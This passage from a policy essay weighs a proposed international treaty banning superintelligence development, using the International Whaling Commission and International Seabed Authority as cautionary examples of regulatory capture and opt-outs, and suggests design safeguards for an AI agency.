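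Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse parts of their treaty, but argue that the present course carries a far greater danger of tyranny, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away or impossible, the treaty would introduce surveillance without preventing this kind of tyranny.

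The International Whaling Commission shows how an international body can give too much influence to those it regulates. Whaling countries set it up in 1946 and for years set catch limits so high that several species nearly disappeared. After its membership changed, the commission voted in 1982 to ban commercial whaling. But its rules let any member opt out by objecting, and Norway did.

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters and legally acts on behalf of all humanity. Once its technical commission recommends a contract, its council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of several groups of states, reject it. The Authority also charges fees for contracts and would collect royalties from mining, so it has a financial interest in approving them. An AI agency funded by licence fees would have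 the same interest. A company may also be able to bypass the Authority. In 2025 a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the Authority.

A treaty on AI could avoid some of these faults. Governments could fund the agency without licence fees, forbid it to train models, and require it to publish its reasons for each decision. They could make refusal the default, let no member opt out while staying in the treaty, and set up an independent court to hear people's challenges to inspections. They could also have one body inspect the chips and another decide whether to lift the ban. None of this would stop a powerful government from leaving the treaty. If the United States or China decided to build superintelligence anyway, the other governments could respond only with sanctions, sabotage or war, and keeping the draft treaty's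 promise to disrupt a forbidden project would be very dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons.
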